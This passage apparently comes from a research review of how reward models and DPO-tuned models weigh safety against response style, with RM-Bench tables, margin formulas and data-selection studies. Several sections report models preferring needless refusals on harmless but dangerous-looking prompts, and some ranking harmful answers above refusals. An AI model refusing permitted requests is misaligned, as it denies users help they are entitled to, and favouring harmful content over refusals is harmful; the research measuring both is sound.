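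Researchers can deal with the unequal doses by grading the size of the style change. *RMGAP* describes each response on five scales (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure) with five levels each. Any two responses to the same prompt must differ by at least 8 steps in total, out of a possible 20. With these grades, a study could report style margins for small, medium and large changes, and find the size, if any, at which the style margin exceeds the safety margin. The weakness is that nobody knows whether the steps are equal, for example whether going from "casual" to "informal" is as big a change as going from "terse" to "concise".

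Harm also needs grading, and in *LEGEND*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2025) do this with a model's internal representations. They average the difference between the model's representations of harmless and harmful responses to the same questions, and treat the result as a safety direction. The distance between two new responses along that direction is their safety margin. They sort these margins into ten bins, each with the same number of response pairs. Adding these grades to the training data made reward models about 2% more accurate at choosing the harmless response. However, the harmless examples came from a template such as "I cannot answer that", so the direction may partly measure refusal wording.

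Whatever the correction, a margin should appear next to the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. Razin, Lin and colleagues report both for implicit rewards, and the two can disagree:

| Training data | Test data | Ranked correctly | Normalised absolute margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs of the same kind | 64.6% | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 72.0% | 0.73 |
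| RewardMATH | Maths problems from another source | 51.5% | 1.04 |

The model that did little better than guessing has the widest margin. These margins are absolute, so they ignore which score is higher and can be large even when the scores are random. Two scores drawn at random from the same bell curve would differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. Signed margins avoid this problem, but a few extreme pairs can still dominate their average.

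### Four responses to one prompt

Choosing better texts removes much of the need for correction. The design uses four responses to a single prompt, one for each combination of safe or unsafe content and plain or favoured style, like the wifi responses in the first table. *RM-Bench* and the *Deep Value Benchmark* cross content with surface traits in a similar way. The rewards below are invented.

| | Plain | Favoured style |
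|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| **Unsafe** | −0.5 | 0.3 |

The safety effect is the average reward advantage of safe over unsafe responses with style held fixed. It is 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5 for plain responses and 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3 for styled ones, so the average is 1.4. The style effect is the average reward advantage of the favoured style with safety held fixed. It is 0.6 for safe responses and 0.8 for unsafe ones, so the average is 0.7. The conflict margin is the reward of the plain safe response minus that of the styled unsafe one, which is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7.

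The conflict margin equals 1.4 − 0.7, and this is no accident of the numbers. Call the four rewards a (safe, plain), b (safe, styled), c (unsafe, plain) and d (unsafe, styled). Then:

safety effect = ½[(a − c) + (b − d)]

style effect = ½[(b − a) + (d − c)]

safety effect − style effect = ½[a − c + b − d − b + a − d + c] = ½[2a − 2d] = a − d

The last expression is the conflict margin. The proof makes no assumption about how safety and style combine, so the identity holds for any four numbers. In the example, styling adds 0.2 more to the unsafe response than to the safe one, but the identity still holds because both effects are averages. The identity can fail if single comparisons replace the averages. Subtracting the style margin between the two safe responses from the safety margin between the two plain ones gives 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, which overstates the conflict margin.

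On any one prompt, the model ranks the plain safe response above the styled unsafe one exactly when the safety effect is larger than the style effect. All four responses share a prompt and a β, so neither the unknown offset nor the choice of β can change which effect is larger. If researchers rescale the rewards, they have to rescale all four in the same way before computing the effects. If they divide the safety effect by one number and the style effect by another, the comparison may no longer match the model's ranking.

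The identity also holds for averages over many prompts, but the average doesn't show how often the model ranks the safe response higher. Conflict margins of 3.0, −0.4 and −0.5 on three prompts average 0.7, even though the model ranks the unsafe response higher on two of them. This is another reason to report the share of correct rankings.

Researchers also have to find out which style the model favours. If they pick the higher-scoring style for each prompt, random variation will always count as a style preference and inflate the style effect. It is safer to identify the favoured style on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another.

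### Checking the texts and the statistics

The design assumes that only style changes between columns and only safety between rows. Language models are convenient for producing the rewrites, but they tend to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) observed in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it has been told to rewrite. Comparing an original with its rewrite then measures the combined effect of the requested change and the corrections.

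To cancel out accidental changes, Reber and colleagues rewrite the text twice and compare the two rewrites. Suppose a plain answer with typos scores 0.2, its formatted rewrite scores 1.0, and a rewrite of that version back into plain text scores 0.5. Comparing the original with the formatted rewrite suggests a style effect of 0.8, but 0.3 of that came from fixing the typos. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing them gives 0.5. Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward simply adds to the other effects. Both conditions are plausible for adding and removing bullet points, but much less plausible for turning a refusal into a working guide to a crime, which involves writing new content. Double rewriting is therefore better suited to measuring style margins than safety margins.

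Someone also has to check that restyling a response hasn't changed its content. For *RMGAP*, two language models reviewed every item for consistent meaning and clear differences in style, a third settled disagreements, and people inspected a random 20%. In a safety study, the reviewers should also confirm that the styled unsafe response is exactly as usable as the plain one, because formatting that makes the steps easier to follow also makes the response more harmful.

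One wording per cell is too few, because the reward depends on the exact tokens. If the rewards of different wordings vary around their cell's average with a standard deviation of 0.6, a conflict margin based on one wording per cell has a standard deviation of 0.85, more than the 0.7 it is meant to detect. Averaging four wordings per cell reduces this to 0.42. The prompt's wording matters too. *RMGAP* has three versions of every prompt and counts a model as consistent only if it ranks the four responses identically under all three.

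Researchers should compute the uncertainty over prompts, because extra wordings of the responses do not replace extra prompts. Suppose a study has 100 prompts, an average conflict margin of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 2.0 between prompts. The standard error is 2.0/√100 = 0.2, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.1. With four wordings for each of the two responses, every prompt has 16 comparisons. Treating all 1,600 as independent would shrink the interval to 0.6–0.8, although the study still covers only 100 prompts. Resampling whole prompts, each with all its responses, avoids this error.

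### How always refusing can pass for a safety priority

The safe response to a harmful request is often a refusal, so a model that gives refusals a high reward everywhere will show a large safety effect even if it doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. To detect this, evaluators can add harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as the question about killing a Linux process, and compare the rewards the model gives to a refusal and a helpful answer. The figures below are invented.

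| Model | Safety effect, harmful prompts | Style effect, harmful prompts | Refusal minus answer, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| E | 1.4 | 0.7 | −1.0 |

D and E have identical results on harmful prompts, including a conflict margin of 0.7. On harmless prompts that only look dangerous, D still scores refusals 1.4 higher than answers, so a general preference for refusing fully explains its safety effect. E scores answers higher than refusals on these prompts. Subtracting the last column from the safety effect gives 0 for D and 2.4 for E, a rough measure of how much each model's preference for refusing depends on actual harm.

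*RMGAP* takes its safety prompts from the safe half of *XSTest* and from FalseReject, a similar collection, but it filters out refusals to get responses with varied styles. Its safety score therefore measures how well a reward model matches style to the user's wishes on harmless requests. Researchers would have to put the refusals back to test for over-refusal.

A second check uses harmful prompts and a safe response that doesn't refuse. For the wifi prompt, the response could suggest asking the neighbour for a guest password, without any "I can't help". If this response scores close to the refusal, the model is probably distinguishing content. If it scores close to the break-in guide, the safety margin depends mostly on the words of refusal. An unsafe response that begins with an apology and then gives the steps also tests this, by combining the wording of a refusal with unsafe content.

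### What data selection takes a margin to mean

Developers also use margins to decide which preference pairs to train on, and they disagree about whether a small margin is good or bad. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, treat a small implicit margin as a sign of a hard and informative pair. They argue from the DPO loss, which weights each pair by σ(−margin). The weight is 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.05 at a margin of 3, so training on a pair the model already separates well changes it little.

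They scored the pairs with an already tuned Llama 3 model and its reference, then trained a different model on the 10% with the smallest margins. On the Skywork dataset, training on the selected tenth gave a length-controlled win rate of 20.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 18.1% for the full dataset. A random tenth reached 19.6%, so more than half of the gain came from using less data. Length also mattered when they trained reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench was 75.9% with their selection, 73.0% with the longest tenth and 71.9% with a random tenth. Averaging the margins per token before selecting lowered accuracy to 74.2%.

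"Smallest" means lowest, including negative values, so the first pairs selected are the ones the scoring model ranks most strongly against the label. Some of these pairs may be model mistakes, and others may be mislabeled.

Wrong labels are the main worry of Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, who recommend keeping the pairs with large margins. They argue that random labelling errors pull a model's learned weights toward zero, and that a label is less likely to be wrong when the margin is wide. Their method combines implicit margins from a small model with margins from an explicit reward model. It clips each margin to a fixed range, maps it onto a scale from 0 to 1 and treats the result as the probability that the label is right. For two sources with probabilities p and q, the combined probability is:

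pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, the result is 0.63. If either is 0 and the other is below 1, the result is 0, so one very low margin is enough to rule out a pair. Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback improved AlpacaEval 2 results by 3 to 8 points compared with training on the full dataset. Clipping is sensible for choosing data but would measure priority poorly, because it makes all margins above the upper limit equal.

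The two selection rules use different scoring models, so they do not necessarily conflict, though they appear to. Deng and colleagues train a small model on a sample of the same dataset, while Qi and colleagues use a fully tuned model from elsewhere. Deng and colleagues also found that implicit and explicit margins correlate only weakly, so a pair can have a large margin of one kind and a small one of the other.

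Huang and colleagues make use of exactly this difference. They select pairs with a large explicit margin and a small implicit one, on the reasoning that the label is clear but the model has not yet learned it:

alignment potential = |explicit margin| − |implicit margin|

The absolute values protect against bad labels. For the mislabelled pair described earlier, a signed version of the formula would give 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and rank the pair near the top. With absolute values the score is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. On AlpacaEval 2, again with length controlled, training on the best 40% of pairs beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points for a Llama model and 6.2 for a Gemma model. With a very small β the formula ranks pairs by explicit margin alone, and with a very large β it ranks them by implicit margin alone.

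*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin as the gap between the quality ratings that a language model gave the two responses. In UltraFeedback, about half the pairs differ by less than one point. DPO worked best on pairs with large gaps and worst on pairs with small ones, but the small-gap pairs became useful when the researchers trained the model only to reproduce the chosen response. Pang and colleagues contrast this approach with *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), which discards the hardest pairs.

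A small margin can thus mean that two responses are about equally good, that the label is wrong, or that the model hasn't learned the difference. A small style margin is ambiguous in the same way, and indicates a weak style preference only if the two responses are known to differ clearly in style. Selecting data by margin can also change how well a model learns safety relative to other skills. When Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on their selected tenth of the Skywork data instead of the full dataset, its accuracy on safety pairs rose from 80.1% to 84.5%, but its accuracy on reasoning fell from 83.5% to 61.4%.

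Developers can also set the balance between objectives themselves. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extend DPO to data with separate labels for harmlessness and helpfulness. Their loss for the helpfulness pairs includes the margin of a harmlessness reward, and a weight w between 0 and 1 sets the balance. For the ideal model, the implicit margin is then:

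w · (helpfulness margin) + (1 − w) · (harmlessness margin)

Suppose a refusal scores 3 points higher than the harmful answer on harmlessness, and the harmful answer scores 2 points higher on helpfulness. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, the model ranks the refusal first as long as w is below 0.6. Doubling the scale of the harmlessness reward would raise that threshold to 0.75. So even a weight that developers choose openly can't be read as a priority until both rewards are on a common scale.

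## Which wins when safety and style conflict?

Researchers would need implicit reward margins for both safety and style, from the same tuned model on the same prompts, to weigh the two directly. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published them. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) comes fairly close. It fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter language models on 1,000 preference pairs, then compared harmful with sound advice on 799 new pairs about subjects such as medicine, personal finance and home safety. But its margins use average log-probabilities per token, and its main comparison gives only the share of pairs on which the harmful response wins. Its pairs are also meant to differ in harm, not in style.

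*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) tracked implicit reward margins during DPO training but grouped them by label quality. Pairs with clean labels ended with a margin of +0.72, and pairs with contradictory labels with −0.22. Razin, Lin and colleagues grouped their margins by the kind of test data, such as chat or maths. Neither study grouped margins by whether safety and style conflict, so the evidence on conflicts consists of accuracies. Most of it is in the appendix of *RM-Bench* (2024), which scored several DPO-tuned chat models by their implicit rewards.

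### Nine comparisons per prompt

For every prompt, *RM-Bench* has a better and a worse response, each in three styles: a short summary, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists). GPT-4o removed the formatting from the Markdown versions to make the plain ones, then summarised those to make the short ones. Pairing each version of the better response with each version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three levels of difficulty.

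| | Worse response: short | Worse response: detailed | Worse response: formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Better response: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Better response: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Better response: formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A model gets a comparison right if it gives the better response a higher reward, by any margin. Easy, normal and hard accuracy are each the average over three cells.

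The safety part has two kinds of prompt. For the 284 should-refuse prompts, such as a request for help getting past a bank's security system, the better response is a refusal by GPT-4o and the worse one is a harmful answer from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed. The 157 should-respond prompts only look dangerous, such as one asking how to bomb an enemy base in the video game Battlefield 3. For these, the better response is a helpful answer and the worse one is a refusal by GPT-4o, which was told to be over-cautious. The chat part tests factual accuracy with a worse response that contains a planted error, such as "entanglement" where the correct word is "superposition".

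If a model favors long, formatted text, the hard comparisons on should-refuse prompts are conflict pairs. By the identity from the four-response design, a hard accuracy of 70% then means safety outweighs style in 70% of these comparisons, but it does not measure by how much.

Short responses to the safety prompts average 25 to 29 tokens, while formatted ones average 385 to 438. The formatted responses also add some new content. In the bank example, the short refusal is a single sentence, while the formatted one suggests contacting the bank's customer service and setting up two-factor authentication. Part of the style effect in these results therefore comes from the added content.

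### How the DPO models rank the responses

The table covers five models with 13 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI tuned the first, tulu-2-dpo-13b, on UltraFeedback. The other four share a reference model, tulu-2-13b, and a training recipe, but each was tuned on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset. HH-RLHF contains human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and Nectar contains responses ranked by GPT-4. StackExchange uses votes from question-and-answer sites, and Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, uses votes from visitors comparing chatbots.

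| Training data | Should-refuse, easy | Should-refuse, normal | Should-refuse, hard | Chat, normal | Chat, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (tulu-2-dpo-13b) | 91.5 | 83.6 | 70.3 | 74.3 | 31.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 89.9 | 95.7 | 98.0 | 71.0 | 73.8 |
| Nectar | 97.1 | 84.5 | 39.4 | 63.6 | 15.1 |
| StackExchange | 89.6 | 76.1 | 49.5 | 73.4 | 38.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | 63.7 | 29.8 | 10.1 | 76.1 | 22.0 |

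Tulu-2-dpo-13b puts safety above style in most conflicts. Its accuracy on should-refuse prompts drops by 13 points when the harmful answer has the richer style. On chat prompts, its accuracy drops by 42 points when the false answer has the richer style, and it then ranks the false answer above the true one about two-thirds of the time.

The Nectar model looks as safe as tulu-2-dpo-13b when style is equal, with a normal accuracy of 84.5% against 83.6%. When safety and style conflict, it ranks the refusal first only 39.4% of the time, 31 points below tulu-2-dpo-13b. This is the clearest case of style overriding safety, and a benchmark that always matched the style of the two responses would have missed it. The StackExchange model ranks the refusal first in 49.5% of conflicts, which is indistinguishable from guessing because the uncertainty with 284 prompts is up to about six points either way.

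The Chatbot Arena model scores the harmful answer above the refusal 70% of the time even when both responses have the same style, so style alone cannot explain the result. The model's safety preference is reversed, and a richer style in the harmful answer strengthens the reversal.

The HH-RLHF model is more accurate on hard comparisons than on easy ones, both for the two kinds of safety prompt and for chat, maths and code, so it seems to favour short, plain text. For this model, safety and style therefore conflict in the easy pairs, where the refusal is long and the harmful answer is short. It still ranks the refusal first in 89.9% of those pairs, the best result of the five.

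Hard accuracy alone can be badly misleading for a model with this leaning. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a DPO-tuned model from Upstage, has a hard accuracy of 95.7% on should-refuse prompts, which suggests that style hardly affects it. But its easy accuracy is 46.7%, which means that when the harmful answer is the shorter or plainer response, the model ranks it above the refusal more often than not.

### How much of this is a taste for refusing

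The should-respond prompts help separate a preference for safety from a general preference for refusals. The next table shows the share of same-style comparisons in which each model scores the refusal higher. For harmless prompts, this share is 100 minus the normal accuracy. The table includes StableLM 2 12B Chat, another DPO-tuned model in the benchmark, as an extreme case.

| Model | Refusal preferred, harmful prompts | Refusal preferred, harmless prompts |
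|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 99.1% | 61.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| Nectar | 84.5% | 9.6% |
| UltraFeedback (tulu-2-dpo-13b) | 83.6% | 9.8% |
| StackExchange | 76.1% | 28.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 29.8% | 5.7% |

The HH-RLHF model gets only 58.6% of the same-style should-respond comparisons right, preferring a needless refusal in the other 41.4%. Part of its excellent score on harmful prompts therefore comes from a general preference for refusals. It still prefers refusals 54 percentage points more often when the request is harmful. The difference is about 75 points for the Nectar model and tulu-2-dpo-13b, so they are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, even though they rank the refusal first less often. StableLM has the highest score on harmful prompts but a difference of only 37 points.

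The Chatbot Arena model, by contrast, usually prefers an answer to a refusal. It prefers refusals for 29.8% of harmful requests and 5.7% of other requests.

Style also affects the should-respond results. On the hard comparisons, where the needless refusal has the richer style, the Nectar model's accuracy drops from 90.5% to 33.1%. The model often ranks a long harmful answer above a short refusal, and a long refusal above a short helpful answer. This fits a strong style preference much better than any particular way of treating harmful content.

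### Why safety may seem stronger than it is

The tulu-2-dpo-13b results don't establish that preference tuning makes models prioritize safety more strongly than truth, because the two comparisons differ in how much the content changes. Replacing a refusal with a plan for a bank robbery changes almost every word, while a planted factual error may change only one.

*RM-Bench* gives the rewards for one such case from URM-LLaMa-3-8B, an explicit reward model. A correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat scores 4.48. The same sentence with the wrong physical concept scores 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence scores 4.66. Correctness adds only 0.01 to the reward, while the extra clause adds 0.19, so style far outweighs content here. The margin for safety would probably be larger than the one for correctness in this example.

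A test of NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately, supports the same conclusion. When the researchers plotted the two scores, better and worse responses formed clearly separate groups only on the safety prompts. They attributed this to how different a refusal is from a harmful answer. The groups overlapped heavily in maths and code, where the errors are subtle.

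The two tests also differ in who wrote the responses. On should-refuse prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and a much smaller model wrote the harmful answers, so a reward could separate them by writing quality. GPT-4o wrote all the chat responses. This probably isn't the main explanation, though, because GPT-4o also wrote both sides of the should-respond pairs, and there tulu-2-dpo-13b's accuracy only drops from 90.2% to 79.4% between normal and hard. Refusals and answers apparently differ a lot and are easy to tell apart, even when the same model wrote both.

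A fair comparison of safety with truth would need harms as subtle as the factual errors, such as a medical answer that is correct except for a dangerous dose. Models that do well on plain refusals might do much worse on such cases.

### How the training data sets the order

The four models trained on 60,000 pairs each had the same starting model and training procedure, so the choice of dataset likely caused the differences between them. Their conflict accuracy on harmful prompts ranged from 10.1% to 89.9%, if the HH-RLHF model's easy comparisons count as its conflicts. Among explicit reward models trained on the same datasets, hard accuracy on should-refuse prompts ranged from 8.3% for Chatbot Arena to 88.3% for HH-RLHF.

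The direction of these results matches what Movva and colleagues found in the raw labels. LMArena voters penalise refusals and reward formatting, and the Chatbot Arena model ranks harmful answers above refusals and rich formatting above plain text. HH-RLHF annotators disfavour responses that engage with harmful requests, and the model trained on their labels is the most accurate of the four on harmful prompts.

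StackExchange votes presumably contain little information about refusals, since few people on a programming or cooking forum respond to a question by declining to answer it. The model trained on them still ranks refusals above harmful answers in 76.1% of same-style comparisons. This may be a by-product of other features that its training rewarded.

The pretrained model also matters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with ones built on Google's Gemma. The two groups differ in how they score words about agency (such as achievement and competence) and communion (such as warmth and care), and the log-probabilities of the underlying models differ in the same way. The same difference appears when the log ratio between a Llama and a Gemma model is treated as an implicit reward. The four models in *RM-Bench* share one pretrained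 model, so their results show that data can reverse the order of safety and style, but not how much of that order came from pretraining.

Developers can unintentionally change the balance between safety and style when they select training data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) annotates the main open datasets for DPO and proposes a recipe for picking the best pairs. It labels every pair for safety but doesn't use those labels in the recipe, citing evidence that safety doesn't correlate significantly with a model's performance after training. Such a recipe could remove many safety pairs or keep nearly all of them while hardly changing the benchmark scores used to guide it.

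Contradictory labels have a surprisingly mild effect. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* describes a DPO run in which the model ended up ranking the responses in contradictory pairs against their labels. The chosen responses had an average implicit reward of −1.22 and the rejected ones −1.00, a margin of −0.22, so both had become less probable than under the reference model. The cleaner pairs in the dataset evidently outweighed the contradictory ones. This could protect a safety preference from scattered labelling mistakes, but not from a dataset like Chatbot Arena, where most labels may favour answering.

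A reward model's order of priorities also seems to carry over to models trained on it. *RM-Bench* used reward models built from the same four datasets to tune language models with reinforcement learning. Scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with the tuned models' results in maths, code and safety. This is weak evidence because there were so few models, although the correlation for *RewardBench* scores was lower, at 0.21.

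### What experts choose when safety is at stake

Voters on a public website may not think much about harm. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians, who should think about it. At least 736 of them, in more than 28 countries, compared 13 language models' answers to medical questions without knowing which model wrote which. They also rated each answer for qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy on a scale from −2 to +2.

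To find out what drove the choices, the researchers took 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings and tried to predict the winner from three groups of features. The safety group contains the ratings for harmlessness and accuracy. The surface group contains length and the ratings for clarity and completeness. The behaviour group records whether an answer refuses or tells the user to seek urgent care. They measured each prediction with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

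R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model) / (log-likelihood of a model with no features)

The score is 0 if the features don't help and 1 if they predict every choice with certainty. A model with no features gives each answer a probability of 0.5 here, so we can convert each score into the geometric mean probability that the fitted model gave to the clinician's actual choice.

| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
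|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| Behaviour (refusing, urging care) | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| Safety (harmlessness, accuracy) | 0.551 | 0.73 |
| Surface (length, clarity, completeness) | 0.588 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.731 | 0.83 |

Surface features explain slightly more than safety does, but the two groups mostly explain the same choices. If they were independent, their combined score would be far higher than 0.731. Adding safety to surface features raises the score by about 0.14, and adding surface features to safety raises it by about 0.18. The clearer answer was usually the safer one too, so a model trained on such pairs could fit most of them by learning either safety or style.

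The group labels also call for some caution. Completeness is hardly a matter of style in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign can be dangerous, and accuracy covers more than safety. If completeness were counted under safety instead of style, safety might well come out ahead. Elhassan and colleagues treat the scores as descriptive.

Their counts of individual votes are more informative. By the clinician's own harmlessness ratings, the chosen answer was safer than the rejected one in 54.0% of votes, equally safe in 42.0%, and less safe in 4.0%. So when the ratings differed, the safer answer won about 93% of the time. The same person gave the ratings and made the choice, which may have made the two more consistent, but there is little sign here that clinicians trade safety for presentation.

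Style more likely gets into the training data through ties. When two answers are equally safe, people have to choose on some other basis, and winning answers were systematically longer. The labels don't show which votes were made this way. With 42% of pairs tied on harmlessness, a model can therefore learn a strong style preference from people who would almost never choose style over safety.

Elhassan and colleagues propose a correction for the rare direct conflicts. They reversed the preference whenever a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy, then recomputed the ranking of the 13 models. Several persuasive but less accurate models moved down. The same step could in principle correct training labels if separate safety ratings have been collected, but it would not affect the ties.

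### Newer reward models

The 2024 scores come from an early generation of models. The best reward model in *RM-Bench*, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had an average accuracy of 70.1% over all four subjects and a hard accuracy of 46.6%. Its successors in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series learned from 26 million preference pairs, selected from a pool of 40 million. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that these newer models are the least swayed by length and formatting on the benchmark. They have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, so the improvement comes from the data and not from size. However, the paper also cites a 2026 study by Fein and colleagues that found persistent biases, including one toward length, in five reward models, some of them from this series.

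Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model, using Gemma 2 9B and an older Skywork dataset of about 75,000 pairs. On should-refuse prompts, its normal accuracy is 98.6% and its hard accuracy is 96.9%. On chat prompts, the figures are 73.2% and 29.9%. The gap between safety and facts is even wider than in tulu-2-dpo-13b. However, these are explicit rewards, and *RM-Bench* found that DPO models and classifiers trained on the same data score differently.

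*Reward Auditor* also found that style is a weak point. On chat prompts, the models it audited were less robust to restyled responses than to altered prompts. Several groups have therefore tried to remove the style preference, and their results are also relevant to safety.

### What happens to safety when style bias is removed

Wang and colleagues use a method called patterning, which keeps the training pairs but changes how much each one counts. They begin with a trained reward model and generate many slightly altered copies of it. For every training pair, they check whether the copies that fit this pair well also do well on the benchmark's hard comparisons. If so, giving the pair more weight should improve hard accuracy. The measure of this is the pair's susceptibility:

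χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

Here φ is a copy's loss on one set of benchmark comparisons, ℓ is its loss on the training pair, L is its average loss on all training pairs, and Cov is the covariance across the copies. A negative χ means that giving the training pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss.

The researchers then set a target. They ask for a lower loss on hard comparisons and a higher loss on easy ones, because a model that relies on style does better on the easy ones than it should. Solving for the smallest changes that would meet the target gives a number s for each pair, and the pair's new weight is:

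ρ = 1 + α · s

The constant α sets the strength of the intervention. The weight came out negative for 5.3% of pairs, so the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels of those pairs. They then retrained the reward model with the new weights. A more detailed version of the method sets separate targets for each of five subjects, giving fifteen targets instead of three. The table lists easy, normal and hard accuracy, in that order, averaged over five training runs.

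| Prompts | Original | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should-refuse | 99.1 / 98.6 / 96.9 | 92.8 / 99.4 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.0 / 97.7 |
| Should-respond | 96.3 / 92.2 / 74.9 | 52.2 / 75.4 / 89.1 | 94.6 / 93.2 / 84.7 |
| Chat | 90.5 / 73.2 / 29.9 | 65.5 / 74.3 / 65.9 | 88.5 / 77.7 / 42.0 |

With three targets, overall hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points. On chat prompts, easy and hard accuracy became equal, so the style preference almost disappeared. But on harmless prompts that look dangerous, the model preferred the needless refusal 24.6% of the time when style was equal, up from 7.8%. When the refusal was shorter or plainer than the helpful answer, the model preferred it almost half the time.

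Wang and colleagues traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response is a refusal and the chosen one is more than twice as long. These pairs resemble the length bias that the method is designed to detect. Their average weight fell to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27.3% of them had their labels swapped, so the model learned to prefer the refusal. Length accounted for about 60% of the lower weights. Resetting these pairs to a weight of 1 shrank the drop in easy accuracy on should-respond prompts from 44.1 points to 13.3 and kept the gain in hard accuracy.

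Refusals are short, so a correction for length also changes how a model scores refusals. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns of such side effects and extends its argument to DPO by treating the implicit reward as the biased measure. Reducing a DPO model's preference for long answers could therefore make it refuse more, although no one seems to have tested this on implicit rewards.

The fifteen targets avoided most of the damage, but hard accuracy rose less (10.2 points), and accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell more, from 77.4% to 73.1%. The three-target version lost only 1.4 points there. *RM-Bench* supplied both the targets and the test, so the gains may be smaller on other conflict pairs. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, though the resulting weights also worked for smaller and larger Gemma 2 models. They helped much less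 with Llama 3.1 8B, where hard accuracy rose by 2.8 points.

SteerRM, which Sun and colleagues published in 2026 and Wang and colleagues use for comparison, is an alternative that needs no new training. It finds internal features of a reward model that respond to Markdown formatting and suppresses them whenever the model scores a response. Its main version raised hard accuracy by up to 10.3 points, and in the model with that gain, it lowered easy accuracy by 5.5 points. SteerRM may be less likely to affect refusals because it targets formatting and not length.

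### When the user asks for a style

These methods treat any effect of style as an error, but users often want a particular style. *RMGAP* tests whether reward models can follow those preferences. Each item has four acceptable responses in different styles, each with a prompt that suits it best. In an item about the meaning of armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition goes with a terse, very formal response, and a request for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community workshop goes with a long, casual one.

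The best of the 24 reward models, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, preferred the suitable response in 70.0% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Picking the right response out of all four was harder, and the highest score was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. The Skywork-Reward-V2 series is therefore only moderately good at detecting when style matters, although it is very good at ignoring irrelevant style.

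The implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B, a DPO-tuned model, scored 55.4%, lower than the 62.7% scored by an explicit reward model from the same family. On the safety prompts, the two scored 55.0% and 63.9%. Those prompts are all harmless, so these figures don't show whether safety or style would win a conflict. They do suggest that the style preferences in an implicit reward are mostly fixed and respond little to the request. For conflict pairs, prompts that don't ask for any style are safest, because otherwise a model that ranks the formatted response first may just be following the user's instructions.

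## Does the implicit reward exaggerate style?

In the *RM-Bench* results, style overrides safety most clearly in the Nectar model, whose implicit reward ranks the refusal first in only 39.4% of conflicts. An explicit reward model trained on the same Nectar pairs ranks it first in 70.0%. A finding that style comes first may therefore depend partly on whether researchers use an implicit or an explicit reward.

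Razin and colleagues argue in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit rewards depend heavily on which words a response uses and less on what it means. If so, a model that reliably avoids harm could still get a small safety margin when the test responses use unfamiliar wording, and style would look stronger than it is.

### How one training step changes each reward

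A language model converts text into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers it uses to predict the next token. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward model multiplies the representation of the whole response by a list of learned weights and adds up the results. An implicit reward comes from the probability of every token in the response. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same pairs and loss.

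Suppose training takes one small step on a pair with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻. Razin and colleagues worked out how this changes the reward of some other response y. To keep the algebra manageable, they assumed that hidden representations stay fixed and that training changes only the last layer. For an explicit reward, the result is:

change in r(y) ∝ h(y) · [h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)]

Here h is the representation of the prompt and response together, and the dot product is large when two representations point the same way. The reward of y rises if y resembles the chosen response y⁺ more than the rejected one. The wording of y matters only through its representation, so its reward can rise even if it shares no words with y⁺.

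For an implicit reward, the change is approximately:

change in r(y) ∝ Σ ρ · [h_k(y) · h_l(y⁺)] − Σ ρ · [h_k(y) · h_l(y⁻)]

Each sum covers every combination of a token k in y and a token l in the training response, and h_k is the representation of the text just before token k. The coefficient ρ depends on the tokens themselves:

ρ = (1 if the two tokens are the same, otherwise 0) − p − q + s

In this formula, p is the probability of y's token in the training response's context, q is the probability of the training token in y's context, and s measures how much the two next-token distributions overlap.

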